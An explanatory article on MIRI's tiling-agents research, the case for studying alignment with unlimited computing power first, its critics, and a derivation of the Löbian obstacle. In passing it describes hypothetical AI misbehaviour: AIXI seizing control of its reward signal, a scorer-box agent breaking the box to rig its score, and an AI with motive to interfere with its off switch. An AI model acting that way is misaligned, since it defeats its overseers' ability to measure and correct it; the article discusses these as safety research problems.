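# Solving alignment problems with unlimited computing power first: the rationale behind tiling-agents research, and its critics

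## What tiling agents are, and what "unlimited compute first" means

Tiling-agents research is a branch of theoretical work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Its central question is when an agent that can rewrite its own program or build other agents would pass its goals and safeguards on to the next version. Most of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released the founding draft in 2013. The name comes from the way tiles repeat across a plane in geometry. A property "tiles" if it repeats from one version of an agent to the next.

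The field is small, but it became a prominent example of a disputed way of choosing research problems. MIRI's researchers looked for problems that nobody could solve even with a computer of unlimited size and speed, and worked on those first, rather than starting from the AI programs of the day. In its 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI framed this rule as asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler, for example with plenty of computing power or a very simple goal.

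### Unbounded and bounded solutions

The vocabulary comes from Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis*. Unbounded analysis means studying what a program would do with unlimited computing power. An unbounded solution is a fully specified procedure that solves a problem in principle but could not run on any real computer, while a bounded solution could run on one.

Chess has an unbounded solution, which Claude Shannon described in 1950 in the first paper on computer chess. A machine could play perfectly by following every legal sequence of moves to the end of the game, then working backwards to the best move now. The tree of sequences is finite, because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no machine could search all of it. Shannon then described imperfect methods that need less computation, such as searching a smaller tree and counting the pieces left on each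 side. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this practical approach. That win came 47 years after Shannon's paper and required several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move.

By Yudkowsky's test, a program is "fully specified" if someone could write it down, at least as pseudo-code, without using a symbol for something they don't know how to compute. Suppose somebody uses a Greek letter for the ideal goodness of a chess move, and says that the ideal chess program computes this for each move and plays the best one. Nobody could program that on any computer, because the letter stands for something its author doesn't know how to compute.

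### Other ways to simplify

Researchers also use "unbounded agent" more loosely, for agents that are unrealistic in ways other than computing power. Yudkowsky treats these separately as "unrealism" and lists four. The agent may know its environment perfectly, and it may be able to simulate that environment in full. Time may run in turns, so the world waits while the agent thinks. A barrier may also separate the agent from the world, letting only sensory information in and motor commands out. MIRI's very simple goal is a fifth unrealistic feature.

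Computing power alone provides none of these. However fast a machine is, it can lack information about its surroundings, and it can be a physical object that someone could unplug. If it shares the world with equally powerful machines, it cannot simulate that world in full.

A mathematical result about an idealised agent depends on all its assumptions together. If the agent fails even with unlimited computing power, faster hardware will not fix the problem. The failure might still come from another assumption, such as the kind of reasoning the model allows.

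### AIXI

The best-known unbounded agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It acts in turns. AIXI sends out an action *a*, and the environment sends back an observation *o* and a reward *r*. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to some last turn *m*, in an environment that AIXI does not know at the start. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for choosing the action at turn *k*:

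$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m)=o_1r_1 \ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum represents AIXI's beliefs. Each *q* is a program that might be running the environment, *U* is the universal computer that executes it, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The sum includes only programs that reproduce the observations and rewards, and it gives longer programs less weight. Ten extra bits cut a program's weight to about a thousandth. The alternating maxima and sums to the left represent planning. For each possible action, AIXI averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, assumes it will take the best action on the next turn, averages again, and continues this way to turn *m*.

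AIXI is uncomputable, so even with unlimited computing time, no ordinary program would produce exactly its choices. The environments it learns about are all computable, so the agent is a different kind of thing from its world.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents that are separate from their environment "dualistic" and compare them to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons while nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, repeat an earlier comparison with Descartes's idea of a mind outside the body. They also point out that AIXI assumes its future versions will go on maximising. This assumption is built into the formula, where every later maximum is the same agent choosing well. It matters for tiling because AIXI never has to judge whether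 a rewritten version of itself deserves trust. Yudkowsky wrote that once the separation is weakened enough for the agent to drop an anvil on its own head, nobody had a solution any more, even with unlimited computing power.

### The tiling problem

Suppose a bakery uses a program that plans deliveries and can edit its own code. Its goal is to deliver the bread by seven. It has written a replacement that plans better routes, and must decide whether to install it. To justify installing it, the program needs to conclude that the replacement will still aim to deliver the bread by seven rather than, say, to minimize fuel costs. If the program installs it, the replacement will eventually face the same decision about its own successor, and so on.

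The tiling problem is to describe an agent that can justifiably approve a successor with the same reasoning and goals. Yudkowsky presents this as the simplest nontrivial case of stable self-modification. An agent that cannot approve a near-copy of itself is unlikely to be able to approve a much smarter successor.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define tiling more exactly. They split an agent into "agent-moments", each of which is the agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. This trust is always relative to some set of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with respect to the modifications that could break those properties.

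Some attractive designs seem unlikely to tile. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantiliser, an agent that picks at random from, for example, the top-scoring one per cent of a range of actions that its designers trust on average, rather than taking the best-scoring action. This guards against actions that score well only because the scoring is faulty. But a quantiliser has no special reason to build the same restraint into its next version, so the safeguard could disappear the first time it rewrites itself. A disastrous goal could also tile as well as a good one, so deciding which properties are worth preserving is a separate problem.

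### Trusting what one cannot predict

With unlimited computing power, the old version of an agent could simulate the new one, look at everything it would do, and approve it if the results are good. Yudkowsky calls this a bad unbounded solution, because an agent must be larger than any agent it simulates exactly. Every successor would therefore have to be weaker than its maker, whereas the usual reason for a rewrite is to get better. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines smarter than themselves.

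That leaves Vingean reflection, which means trusting another agent through general reasoning about how it decides, without predicting its exact actions. People do this all the time. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, somebody visiting a new city plans the driving route beforehand but not each step, and leaves the rest to a future self. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play against Kasparov, but they had good grounds to believe it would play to win because they knew how it searched the tree of moves.

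This is harder to state mathematically. The standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent maximises expected utility, assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows its successor's program, it also knows every action the successor will take, so it never has to decide whether to trust the successor.

MIRI's researchers turned to formal proof instead. A proof can establish something general about a program without anyone running it on every input, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without trying every pair. In the tiling formalism, the successor's actions appear only in statements of the form "for every action that the successor might take". *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) adds a practical reason.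 Engineers already use formal logic where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and an AI system might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself. MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs, but proof was the best formal model of abstract reasoning it had.

The usual set-up keeps the idealisations that agents are deterministic, the environment follows known rules, and the search for proofs has no time limit. But the agent's own program is part of the world it acts on, and the agent cannot simulate its successor. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, even leaving the code unchanged is an action that the agent has to justify like any other.

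### Löb's theorem

An agent of this kind departs from its default behaviour only when it has proved that the new action serves its goal, and its successor works the same way. To approve the successor, the agent must infer "this action is good" from "my successor will have proved that this action is good". A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits when the agent can make this inference.

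A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving sentences from them. The standard axioms of arithmetic are one example, and systems at least that strong can express sentences about their own proofs. Pick any such sentence P. It would be natural to want the system to vouch for itself on the matter of P, by proving "if P is provable here, then P". Löb's theorem is that if a formal system proves this, it already proves P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the symbols are:

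$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

A consistent system therefore cannot prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the system proves it. It can prove this only for sentences that it proves anyway. As a result, in the straightforward set-up, a self-modifying agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that uses the same proof system. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

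### From 2013 to the present

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft was about 20,000 words long and written for mathematicians. According to its announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they had refined the work at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano and another in April 2013. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, wrote the main papers of the next two years. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced their work on self-reference on 6 May 2014. Later that year, their research agenda made Vingean reflection one of four topics under "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for its work on principled theories of reasoning and decision. The other three were realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but take too much computation to work out.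 A report on Vingean reflection alone followed on 15 January 2015.

By 2019 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, had made tiling part of "embedded agency", a wider account of agents that are part of the world they act on. They noted that the results on Vingean reflection so far covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough threshold. There has been less of this work since, but it continues. The draft by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, dated 11 March 2025, sketches tiling theorems for updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the response it would have wanted to commit to before seeing the evidence. *Abram Demski*, his page on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, listed him in late 2026 at an organisation called AFFINE. He was taking on fellows to study how an agent can trust itself, as the simpler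 case to settle before asking how people can justifiably trust AI.

### The question at issue

The researchers who found the obstacle saw early that it might come from the use of formal logic and have little to do with self-modifying agents. Soares and Fallenstein granted that such results "may seem like artifacts of models rooted in formal logic", but did not think this worry was fatal. Yudkowsky thought it quite possible that the logical set-up had introduced a problem that agents reasoning with probabilities would never face. He responded with a challenge to show how probabilistic reasoning resolves it.

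A formalism artefact is a difficulty that comes from the chosen mathematical framework and disappears in another reasonable one. For example, the North Pole has no definite longitude because of how the coordinate grid is drawn, and a different grid removes the problem. The distortion of distances on flat maps is not an artefact, because the Earth is round and every projection distorts some of them.

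The word "reasonable" matters in the definition because a framework in which the agent simulates its successor also removes the obstacle, but only by assuming away what the researchers wanted to explain. The dispute is over what to conclude when an idealised agent, with all the computing power it could use, still cannot justify trusting its successor. The failure could reveal a real gap in what people understand about reasoning and trust, or it could be a product of the idealised setting.

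## The argument for unlimited computing power first, and whether it is valid

In July 2015 MIRI had three researchers and many more open problems than they could study. Nate Soares explained in *MIRI's Approach* how they chose between them. MIRI first asked what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler, then applied three criteria to the resulting problems. A problem had to be tractable, so that mathematicians could make progress on it straight away; uncrowded, meaning that ordinary research on making AI more capable was unlikely to solve it anyway; and critical, meaning that people could not safely leave it to a machine before solving it themselves. Soares expected AI systems to take over a good deal of technical work eventually, but he thought it hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. The tiling problem fits the last criterion well, because an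 agent that designs its own successor has to design reliable reasoning.

Soares did not expect much disagreement about the filters. He set out to defend the claim that asking his question reveals problems whose solutions will make AI safer, whatever its eventual design.

Soares also based part of his defence on the limits of testing. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects designs over many generations, to produce an oscillating circuit. One design ignored the capacitors, which human engineers rely on for oscillators, and used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver to amplify a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation would probably have missed this, since nobody would have thought to simulate radio waves. Soares concluded that testing is essential, but that the designers of a machine smarter than people also need to understand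 how its search for solutions works. The example is a good argument for understanding, but it doesn't show where that understanding should come from. Someone could accept the argument and study trained neural networks rather than start with unlimited computing power.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares's main example, in MIRI's post, is a Jupiter-sized computer with an internet connection and some robotic factories and laboratories. The task is to program it with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. It doesn't matter what the computer takes apart to get the carbon. In 2015, nobody knew how to write this program.

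By comparison, brute force can solve a task in which a box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A cut-down AIXI would do very well at this, treating every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works. It would need an absurd amount of computing power, but people know how to write it. The box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to break it open and rig the score.

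Soares used the contrast to divide the open problems of AI into those that people know how to solve in principle but not in practice, and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. He called the division imperfect, but it explains how MIRI saw its work. On this view, deep learning is a powerful way of making brute-force solutions practical, and most of the field was working on problems of the first kind. MIRI chose problems that nobody could yet solve by brute force.

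Making diamond was one of those because it comes without a score. With the box, the program only has to use each hypothesis to predict what number will come out, and never needs to look inside the hypothesis. To make diamond, it has to build a model of the world, predict what each plan would do, then find the carbon atoms in the prediction and count their bonds. A hypothesis that is an arbitrary computer program has no part labelled "carbon". Even if the first model was made of labelled atoms, the diamond-making program could discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and would then have to recognise diamond in a new model that might lack those labels. It would be much easier to have a person press a reward button whenever diamond appeared, but Soares doubted that good behaviour in a very intelligent system would always come down to maximising a signal that a much less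 intelligent supervisor controls.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, had posed the problem three months earlier and noted that its simple goal avoids the need to spell out human values, which are far more complicated than carbon bonds. But even a computer the size of Jupiter is a physical object in the world, so the program has to avoid wrecking its own hardware and decide whether to trust the agents it builds. Tiling is therefore one part of the diamond problem. Yudkowsky also described an easier version in which the computer sits outside the world, as AIXI does, and no other agent is trying to predict it. He thought the main difficulty left in that version would be recognising diamond, which was also unsolved.

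In a comment, Paul Christiano doubted that making diamond was much easier than the problem people really care about. If he was right, the simplification did not help much. He suggested imagining a world full of reflective oracles, which are idealised computers that can answer questions about one another.

### The argument in steps

Soares's post and Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* share a core argument. In numbered form it goes like this:

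1. Every bounded solution is also an unbounded solution, because a program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one.
2. For some central problems of AI safety, nobody knows an unbounded solution.
3. So nobody knows a bounded solution to those problems either.
4. People who cannot state a solution even with unlimited computing power are confused about what the program has to do.
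5. So researchers should work on the unbounded problem first.

The conclusion that nobody knows a bounded solution follows deductively from the two premises. The premise that every bounded solution is also an unbounded one generally holds, since a program that runs on a laptop will also run on a bigger machine. But it can fail when several powerful agents share a world, and this exception matters for tiling. The premise that nobody knows an unbounded solution needs a date, because it describes what was known at a particular time.

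The claim about confusion is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky reasons that someone who can't write the program, even for an imaginary computer, doesn't know what kind of work it must do. That is fair, but the converse does not hold, because someone can have a solution and still be confused. A trained neural network is a fully specified program, made up of a long list of numbers and a rule for combining them. If such a network reliably made diamond, it would count as a bounded solution and so as an unbounded one, and the people who trained it might understand no more than before. Soares considered this possibility in the comments below MIRI's post, where he imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI models the world. One possible reply, he wrote, was that nobody knows and it is "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". He strongly expected that the programmer would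 instead explain the algorithm. So the connection between solving the problem and understanding it depended partly on a forecast about how people would build AI.

The last step, "work there first", is a bet even if all the earlier steps are true. Anyone who finds a bounded solution also has an unbounded one, but that doesn't show which search would succeed sooner. Somebody could look for the practical program directly. To justify starting with the unbounded problem, one has to believe that its solution is easier to find, that it will teach something useful for the bounded one, and that there is time for both.

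There are reasons to believe the first two. Donald Hobson pointed out in a later discussion of the method that brute-force search is a simpler idea than backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each number in a neural network. Soares argued that researchers want the concepts that come with an unbounded program, as game trees came with Shannon's perfect chess player, and never aimed to run the program itself. The timing is harder to defend. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, a reply to reviews that a grant-maker had commissioned, printed an email in which Yudkowsky described the expected order of work, using the example of an AI with an off switch that it has no motive to interfere with. In his account, people first have to see that this is an open problem, and then they solve it in unbounded form. A version that works with whatever machine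 learning people are using by then comes "much later". If powerful AI arrives before that version does, the unbounded solution is worth a lot less.

Yudkowsky had two other reasons, which do not depend on the numbered steps. One was that a fully specified agent gives people something definite to argue about. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had meant something else, because the formula was there to check. The other was that making an agent more powerful "may sometimes" bring it closer to the ideal and remove the quirks of its particular algorithm, as seems to have happened with chess programs. An analysis of the ideal would then become more accurate as AI improved. But he did not claim that this always happens, and it is not obvious what the ideal is for tiling.

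### Yudkowsky's safeguards

The classic danger of this kind of work is that nobody can run the code. *Unbounded analysis* includes several checks meant to make up for this.

One way to check whether you understand a problem is to ask "Can I write code yet?" Yudkowsky imagined someone who has used a Greek letter to stand for the ideal goodness of a chess move and now tries to program it. The programmer writes the parts that display the board and read the opponent's moves, and uses random numbers for the goodness of each move until there is time to write that module. On turning to that module, the programmer has no idea what to put in it, and discovers this by trying to write the program, before anything has run and failed. Yudkowsky thought that people who know this feeling can reach it much faster at a whiteboard, by trying and failing to write pseudo-code.

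A researcher can also hide the confusing part of a problem in an unspecified term. For example, AIXI cannot account for damage to its own hardware. Suppose somebody proposes an agent that adds up an action's expected rewards as usual, then adds a term for the value of the action's effects on the agent's own processing or hardware. Nobody has said how to compute this term, and it contains the whole of the original problem, so the new formula is no longer an unbounded solution.

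The opposite mistake is to simplify the confusing part away. The main sign of this, according to Yudkowsky, is that the paper was too easy to write. He advised researchers with such a solution to say exactly what is wrong with it and turn that complaint into a new requirement. In his example, tiling, he complained that exact simulation works only on weaker successors, and this became the requirement of Vingean reflection. The next attempt was the agent that searches for proofs without a time limit. Nobody could make that agent tile, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the new set-up had exposed at least one real confusion.

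These checks work well against vagueness and against problems that have become too easy, but much less well against a problem that is hard only because of how it was set up. Every new requirement makes the remaining problem harder, and a series of individually sensible requirements could produce a puzzle that no real system will ever face. Yudkowsky answered this worry by challenging critics to show how probabilistic reasoning would avoid the trouble, which puts the burden of proof on them. His 2016 email comes closer to providing a check against needless difficulty. He wrote that when a MIRI solution looks hard, the researchers are flailing around in a subject they find confusing, and that techniques fit for a real AI will probably have very simple cores. By that standard, the more intricate results on tiling were at best intermediate steps.

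### Cannonballs and rockets

Yudkowsky's best-known defence of the tiling problem is *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no theory of how things move in space. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which worries that a rocket aimed at the Moon will not get there. Her colleagues are studying the "tiling positions" problem, which is how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth through the same points. They assume a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. Alfonso, a sceptic, objects that nobody is going to travel to the Moon by cannon.

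Beth knows that, but she argues that anyone able to plot a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She uses cannons because people have been calculating the paths of cannonballs since the sixteenth century. Her colleagues could not even prove that a realistic rocket won't fly round the Earth in a perfect square. She says a solution might reveal something fundamental about motion in space, but it might not.

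In the comparison, the cannonball that returns to its starting point stands for an agent that approves a successor like itself, and the mathematics of cannons stands for formal logic. MIRI used formal logic because it had no better tool, and Soares was happy to switch to better ones as they became available.

MIRI's researchers treated the failure as a symptom of a deeper problem. The dialogue corrects the common misreading that they were forecasting that a future AI would freeze up over a theorem in logic, since Beth doesn't expect rockets to fall out of cannons either. The dialogue also shows that the main disagreement is over how far away a solution is. Beth puts the present chance of hitting the Moon at about zero. Someone who thinks existing designs are nearly right and need a few corrections has little reason to spend years on idealized problems like Beth's cannonballs.

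But readers of the dialogue know how space travel turned out. Lessons about cannonballs carry over to rockets because the same law of gravity governs both. Nobody working on tiling knew whether agents that act on proofs share any such law with future AI systems. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later reply, objects on different grounds that Newtonian mechanics was useful but not sufficient for reaching the Moon, and that many of the other problems were at least as difficult as the theory.

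### Whether extra computing power can mislead

Jacob Cannell opened the debate below MIRI's post by suggesting that a lot of computing power might make the problem harder. He argued that a program with enormous resources will naturally predict far into the future, where the possibilities multiply and defining what is good across all of them becomes almost impossible. He thought it might be easier to start with a small model of the world and extend the model and the values together, as children do. Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can "just... not use it", so at worst the extra power makes the problem no easier.

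Cannell answered that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. For example, someone who wants to simulate an infinite universe and assumes plenty of computing power will think about how to compute all of it. Some video games instead compute only what they need to show the player, so the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the world. A programmer who is short of computing power is far more likely to think of that method.

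Both were right about different things. Any solution that works with limited computing power also works with more, which is all that the premise about bounded and unbounded solutions requires. But extra power can remove a hint that would have led someone to the solution, which is a reason against working on the unbounded problem first.

Cannell also expected practical AI to be a mass of approximations too complicated to analyse formally. Soares pointed out that people could have said the same in the 1970s about expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules. In his account, Judea Pearl and others then worked out how to reason about probabilities with graphs, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Cannell countered that Pearl's methods had taken over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while hand-written rules continued to dominate robotics, computer vision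 and speech recognition for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

Kaj Sotala made Cannell's point about hints more precise. He wrote that assuming unlimited computing power may direct attention to the wrong questions, even if it does not make a problem literally harder, and he suspected that this had happened with diamond. AIXI has enough computing power to use a single true model of the world, built up from the smallest parts, so anyone who starts from AIXI will ask what happens when the true model turns out not to contain carbon atoms as basic objects. A real system has no single true model and instead switches between rough and detailed ones, using the detailed ones only where the precision is worth the extra computation. Sotala argued that the original question does not make sense for such a system. The problem becomes how to keep the right arrangement of particles in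 the detailed model connected to "carbon atom" in the rough one, and how to make sure that the system's goals go on using that concept.

Soares did not answer Sotala directly. He had already told Cannell that he would readily accept an answer that relied heavily on statistical modelling, so he was not committed to AIXI's way of building models. Sotala's question also recognisably derives from the old one, and a larger computer does not answer it. But his objection does weaken the argument based on the filters. Sotala expected that AI researchers would need an answer before they could build any general AI, and that they would find it by experiment whether or not they cared about safety. If so, the problem was never uncrowded, and assuming unlimited computing power had helped to hide that.

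### Two weaker versions

Two posts from 2020 defend a more modest claim. In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2020), used the analogy of planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. The driver plans the route around the roads rather than the petrol stations, because petrol stations are everywhere. With an electric car, charging stations would matter much more to the plan. Computing power and data are both becoming more plentiful in AI, so Wentworth proposed treating them like petrol stations. Problems that more computing power or data would solve count as easy, and the remaining problems are the ones to plan around. He also treated accurate prediction as easy to obtain, and asked what would still go wrong if an AI modelled the world perfectly well.

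This version doesn't depend on a claim about confusion. It rests on an economic trend, and it offers a way to locate the hard parts of a problem but not a theory of how to solve them. John Maxwell objected in the comments that some failures appear only in the limit of unlimited computing power. His example was the worry that some of the programs weighed by Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, might contain agents that distort the predictions. No existing algorithm has this problem, and nobody plans to run Solomonoff induction.

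Wentworth agreed that a difficulty with one particular algorithm with unlimited computing power does not show that the problem is hard. Removing a constraint lets people use more computing power without obliging them to, so any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one. He wrote that if the relaxed problem ever seems harder, somebody has made a mistake. A problem becomes a good candidate for a hard problem only when nobody knows any way to solve it even without the constraint, and a theorem showing that one kind of agent fails does not meet that standard.

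Alex Turner (2020) gives an even more general version in *Problem relaxation as a tactic*. He advised researchers to drop constraints until the problem is only a little confusing, while keeping some of the difficulty. In 2018 he was trying to define the "impact" of an AI's actions, so that designers could penalise side effects such as broken vases. With Shannon and Hutter in mind, he tried assuming infinite computing power, but was still confused. He then imagined that somebody had written down exactly what people want, and it became almost obvious that an action has a bad impact if it reduces how well those wants can still be met. Since nobody has such a description, he instead penalised the AI for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals.

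Turner's example is a single case, and he admits to having tidied up the story. But it is some evidence against the rule of assuming unlimited computing power first, because that assumption did not help. Soares had allowed for other starting points in a footnote to his post, which mentioned that some people preferred to ask whether aligned AI would follow from reliable predictions of human behaviour. The numbered argument gives no reason to drop the limit on computing power before other constraints. Turner also warned that relaxing a problem does not work well if the problem is badly posed, and gave free will as an example.

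### Two players without limits

Wentworth's rule that a relaxed problem is never harder has the same exception as the premise that any solution that works with bounded computing power also works with unlimited computing power. Eli Sennesh came close to identifying this exception in the 2015 debate. He argued that two agents with unlimited resources cannot reason about each other, because each can run for any finite number of steps but would need infinitely many to account for everything the other might do. He told MIRI's researchers that the result is "a bunch of paradox theorems making your job a lot harder". He preferred to start with strictly finite resources and treat the infinite case as a limit.

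Matching pennies, a standard example in game theory, illustrates the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. Anna wins if the choices match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each can simulate the other perfectly before choosing. Anna will then play whatever Ben plays, and Ben will play the opposite of whatever Anna plays. But if their choices match, Ben has failed to play the opposite of Anna's choice, and if they differ, Anna has failed to copy Ben. No pair of moves is therefore consistent with both players predicting each other correctly, and more computing power cannot change that. If the players are ordinary programs, Anna's simulation of Ben contains Ben's simulation of Anna, which contains another simulation of Ben, and so on, so neither program ever chooses a move.

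The paradox disappears if Anna has a billion steps and Ben has a million. Even if she needs a hundred steps to simulate each step of Ben's program, she can run it to the end in a hundred million steps, copy his move and win. Ben cannot finish simulating her, so he has to use some simpler rule, which she can also predict.

If Anna always has a thousand times as many steps as Ben, she wins however large the numbers get, and Ben wins if the advantage is his. So there is no general result as both players approach unlimited power, because the winner depends on who stays ahead. The game between two unlimited players is therefore not the limit of the finite games in any useful sense.

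Ben could also protect himself with a coin that Anna cannot predict. If he plays heads at random half the time, he wins half the games on average against anybody. With coins allowed, even two unlimited players have a consistent way to play, and reflective oracles use this. So the contradiction arises only when both players have unlimited prediction and neither can randomize.

### When a bounded solution is not an unbounded one

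Anna's program is a perfect bounded solution to the problem of beating a player with a million steps. If both players' limits are removed, she can follow Soares's advice by ignoring the extra power and running the same program. But that solution no longer works, because Ben can now predict her and win every game.

In symbols, let *S*(*c*, *E*) be the set of programs that solve a problem in an environment *E* using at most *c* steps. If *c*′ is a larger allowance, then

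$$S(c,E) \subseteq S(c',E)$$

because a program that fits within the smaller allowance also fits within the larger one. This is the sound version of the premise, and both Soares's reply to Cannell and Wentworth's rule depend on it. It holds for a fixed environment. If the other agents also get more power, the environment changes from *E* to some *E*′, and a program in *S*(*c*, *E*) may not be in *S*(*c*′, *E*′) at all. In other words, the premise holds when researchers remove the limits from one agent and leave everything else alone, and it can fail when they remove the limits from every agent. Yudkowsky's own description of AIXI in *Unbounded analysis* respects this. He allowed the agent unlimited computing power and expressly did not allow it to the environment.

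Tiling is an uncomfortable case for this argument because the agent's successor is part of its environment, and in the usual set-up both can search for proofs without limit. A real agent with good grounds for trusting a real successor would therefore not automatically be a solution to the idealised problem, and the lack of an idealised solution does not prove that real agents will be unable to trust their successors. Tiling differs from matching pennies, though, because Ben is trying to be unpredictable to Anna, while a successor is supposed to share its maker's goals, so nothing forces the same contradiction. Löb's theorem also has versions for proofs of limited length, so putting the limits back does not obviously remove the obstacle.

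The tiling set-up removes some constraints but also adds one, because the agent has to act on proofs. The numbered argument requires a problem that nobody can solve by any means, but a result about proof-based agents covers only those agents. Soares, who did not expect practical AI to be based on logic, argued in 2016 that if a real system's rules of thumb approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work too well either. He added that diagonalisation, the self-referential construction behind theorems like Löb's, is not specific to logic-based systems.

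The word "probably" matters there because an approximation can succeed where the ideal is impossible, if the impossibility comes from a situation that the approximation never meets. Anna, with her billion steps, approximates a perfect predictor. Two perfect predictors cannot both exist in her game, yet she does very well against Ben. Whether the same is true of the Löbian obstacle depends on what its proof uses.

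## Evidence from proofs: why a logical agent cannot trust its copy

In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derived the Löbian obstacle for agents that act only on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar agent with two components. A clever but unreliable component proposes an action, along with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default. The other component checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default, which could be to do nothing.

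The designers can trust this agent because it either has a proof that its action is good or takes the default. Proofs in a standard formal system are reliable, so the agent is safe either way. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to use the same argument to trust a successor with the same design. But the agent would then have to prove that its own system's proofs are reliable, which Löb's theorem rules out if the system is consistent.

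### The derivation

Suppose the bakery's delivery program works like this, and T is the formal system whose proofs it accepts. The program is considering a replacement that plans better routes and also accepts only proofs in T. For any action *b*, let D(*b*) mean "the replacement does *b*" and let G(*b*) mean "*b* delivers the bread by seven". As before, □ means "T proves", and ⊢ marks what T in fact proves.

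The old program can read the replacement's code and see that it never acts without a proof:

$$T \vdash D(b) \to \Box G(b)$$

In words, T proves that if the replacement does *b*, then there is a proof in T that *b* delivers the bread by seven. (The default needs no proof, so the old program has to check it separately.) But to approve the replacement, the old program needs to know that the replacement's actions will really work:

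$$T \vdash D(b) \to G(b)$$

To get from the first line to the second, it needs the claim that whatever T proves about deliveries is true:

$$T \vdash \Box G(b) \to G(b)$$

It needs this for every *b*, because it cannot predict which actions the replacement will choose. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this claim about an action, then T already proves that the action works:

$$T \vdash G(b)$$

One possible action is driving the van into the river, so T would prove that doing this delivers the bread by seven, and the old program would accept the proof. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default.

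If T proves only true statements, it cannot supply the missing step for the river. The old program cannot rule out that the replacement will find a proof in T that driving into the river is a good idea. No such proof exists, but T cannot prove this.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

Let P be the false sentence that driving into the river delivers the bread by seven, and suppose T proves □P → P. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". Kurt Gödel showed how to construct such self-referential sentences in arithmetic by encoding sentences as numbers.

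The proof also relies on three conditions. Whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves it. T can prove that it has this property. And T can prove that its proofs combine, so that a proof of "if A, then B" and a proof of A together give a proof of B. T then proves each line of this table:

| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". |
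| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent sentence. |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | So if T proves L, and proves that it proves L, then it proves P. |
| 4 | □L → □□L | If T proves L, it does prove that it proves L. |
| 5 | □L → □P | So if T proves L, it proves P. |
| 6 | □L → P | By assumption, if T proves P, then P. So if T proves L, then P. |
| 7 | L | Step 6 is equivalent to L. |
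| 8 | □L | T has just proved L, so it proves that it proves L. |
| 9 | P | This follows from steps 6 and 8. |

Only step 6 uses the assumption that T's proofs about P are reliable. The argument doesn't depend on what P is or how long T takes to find a proof.

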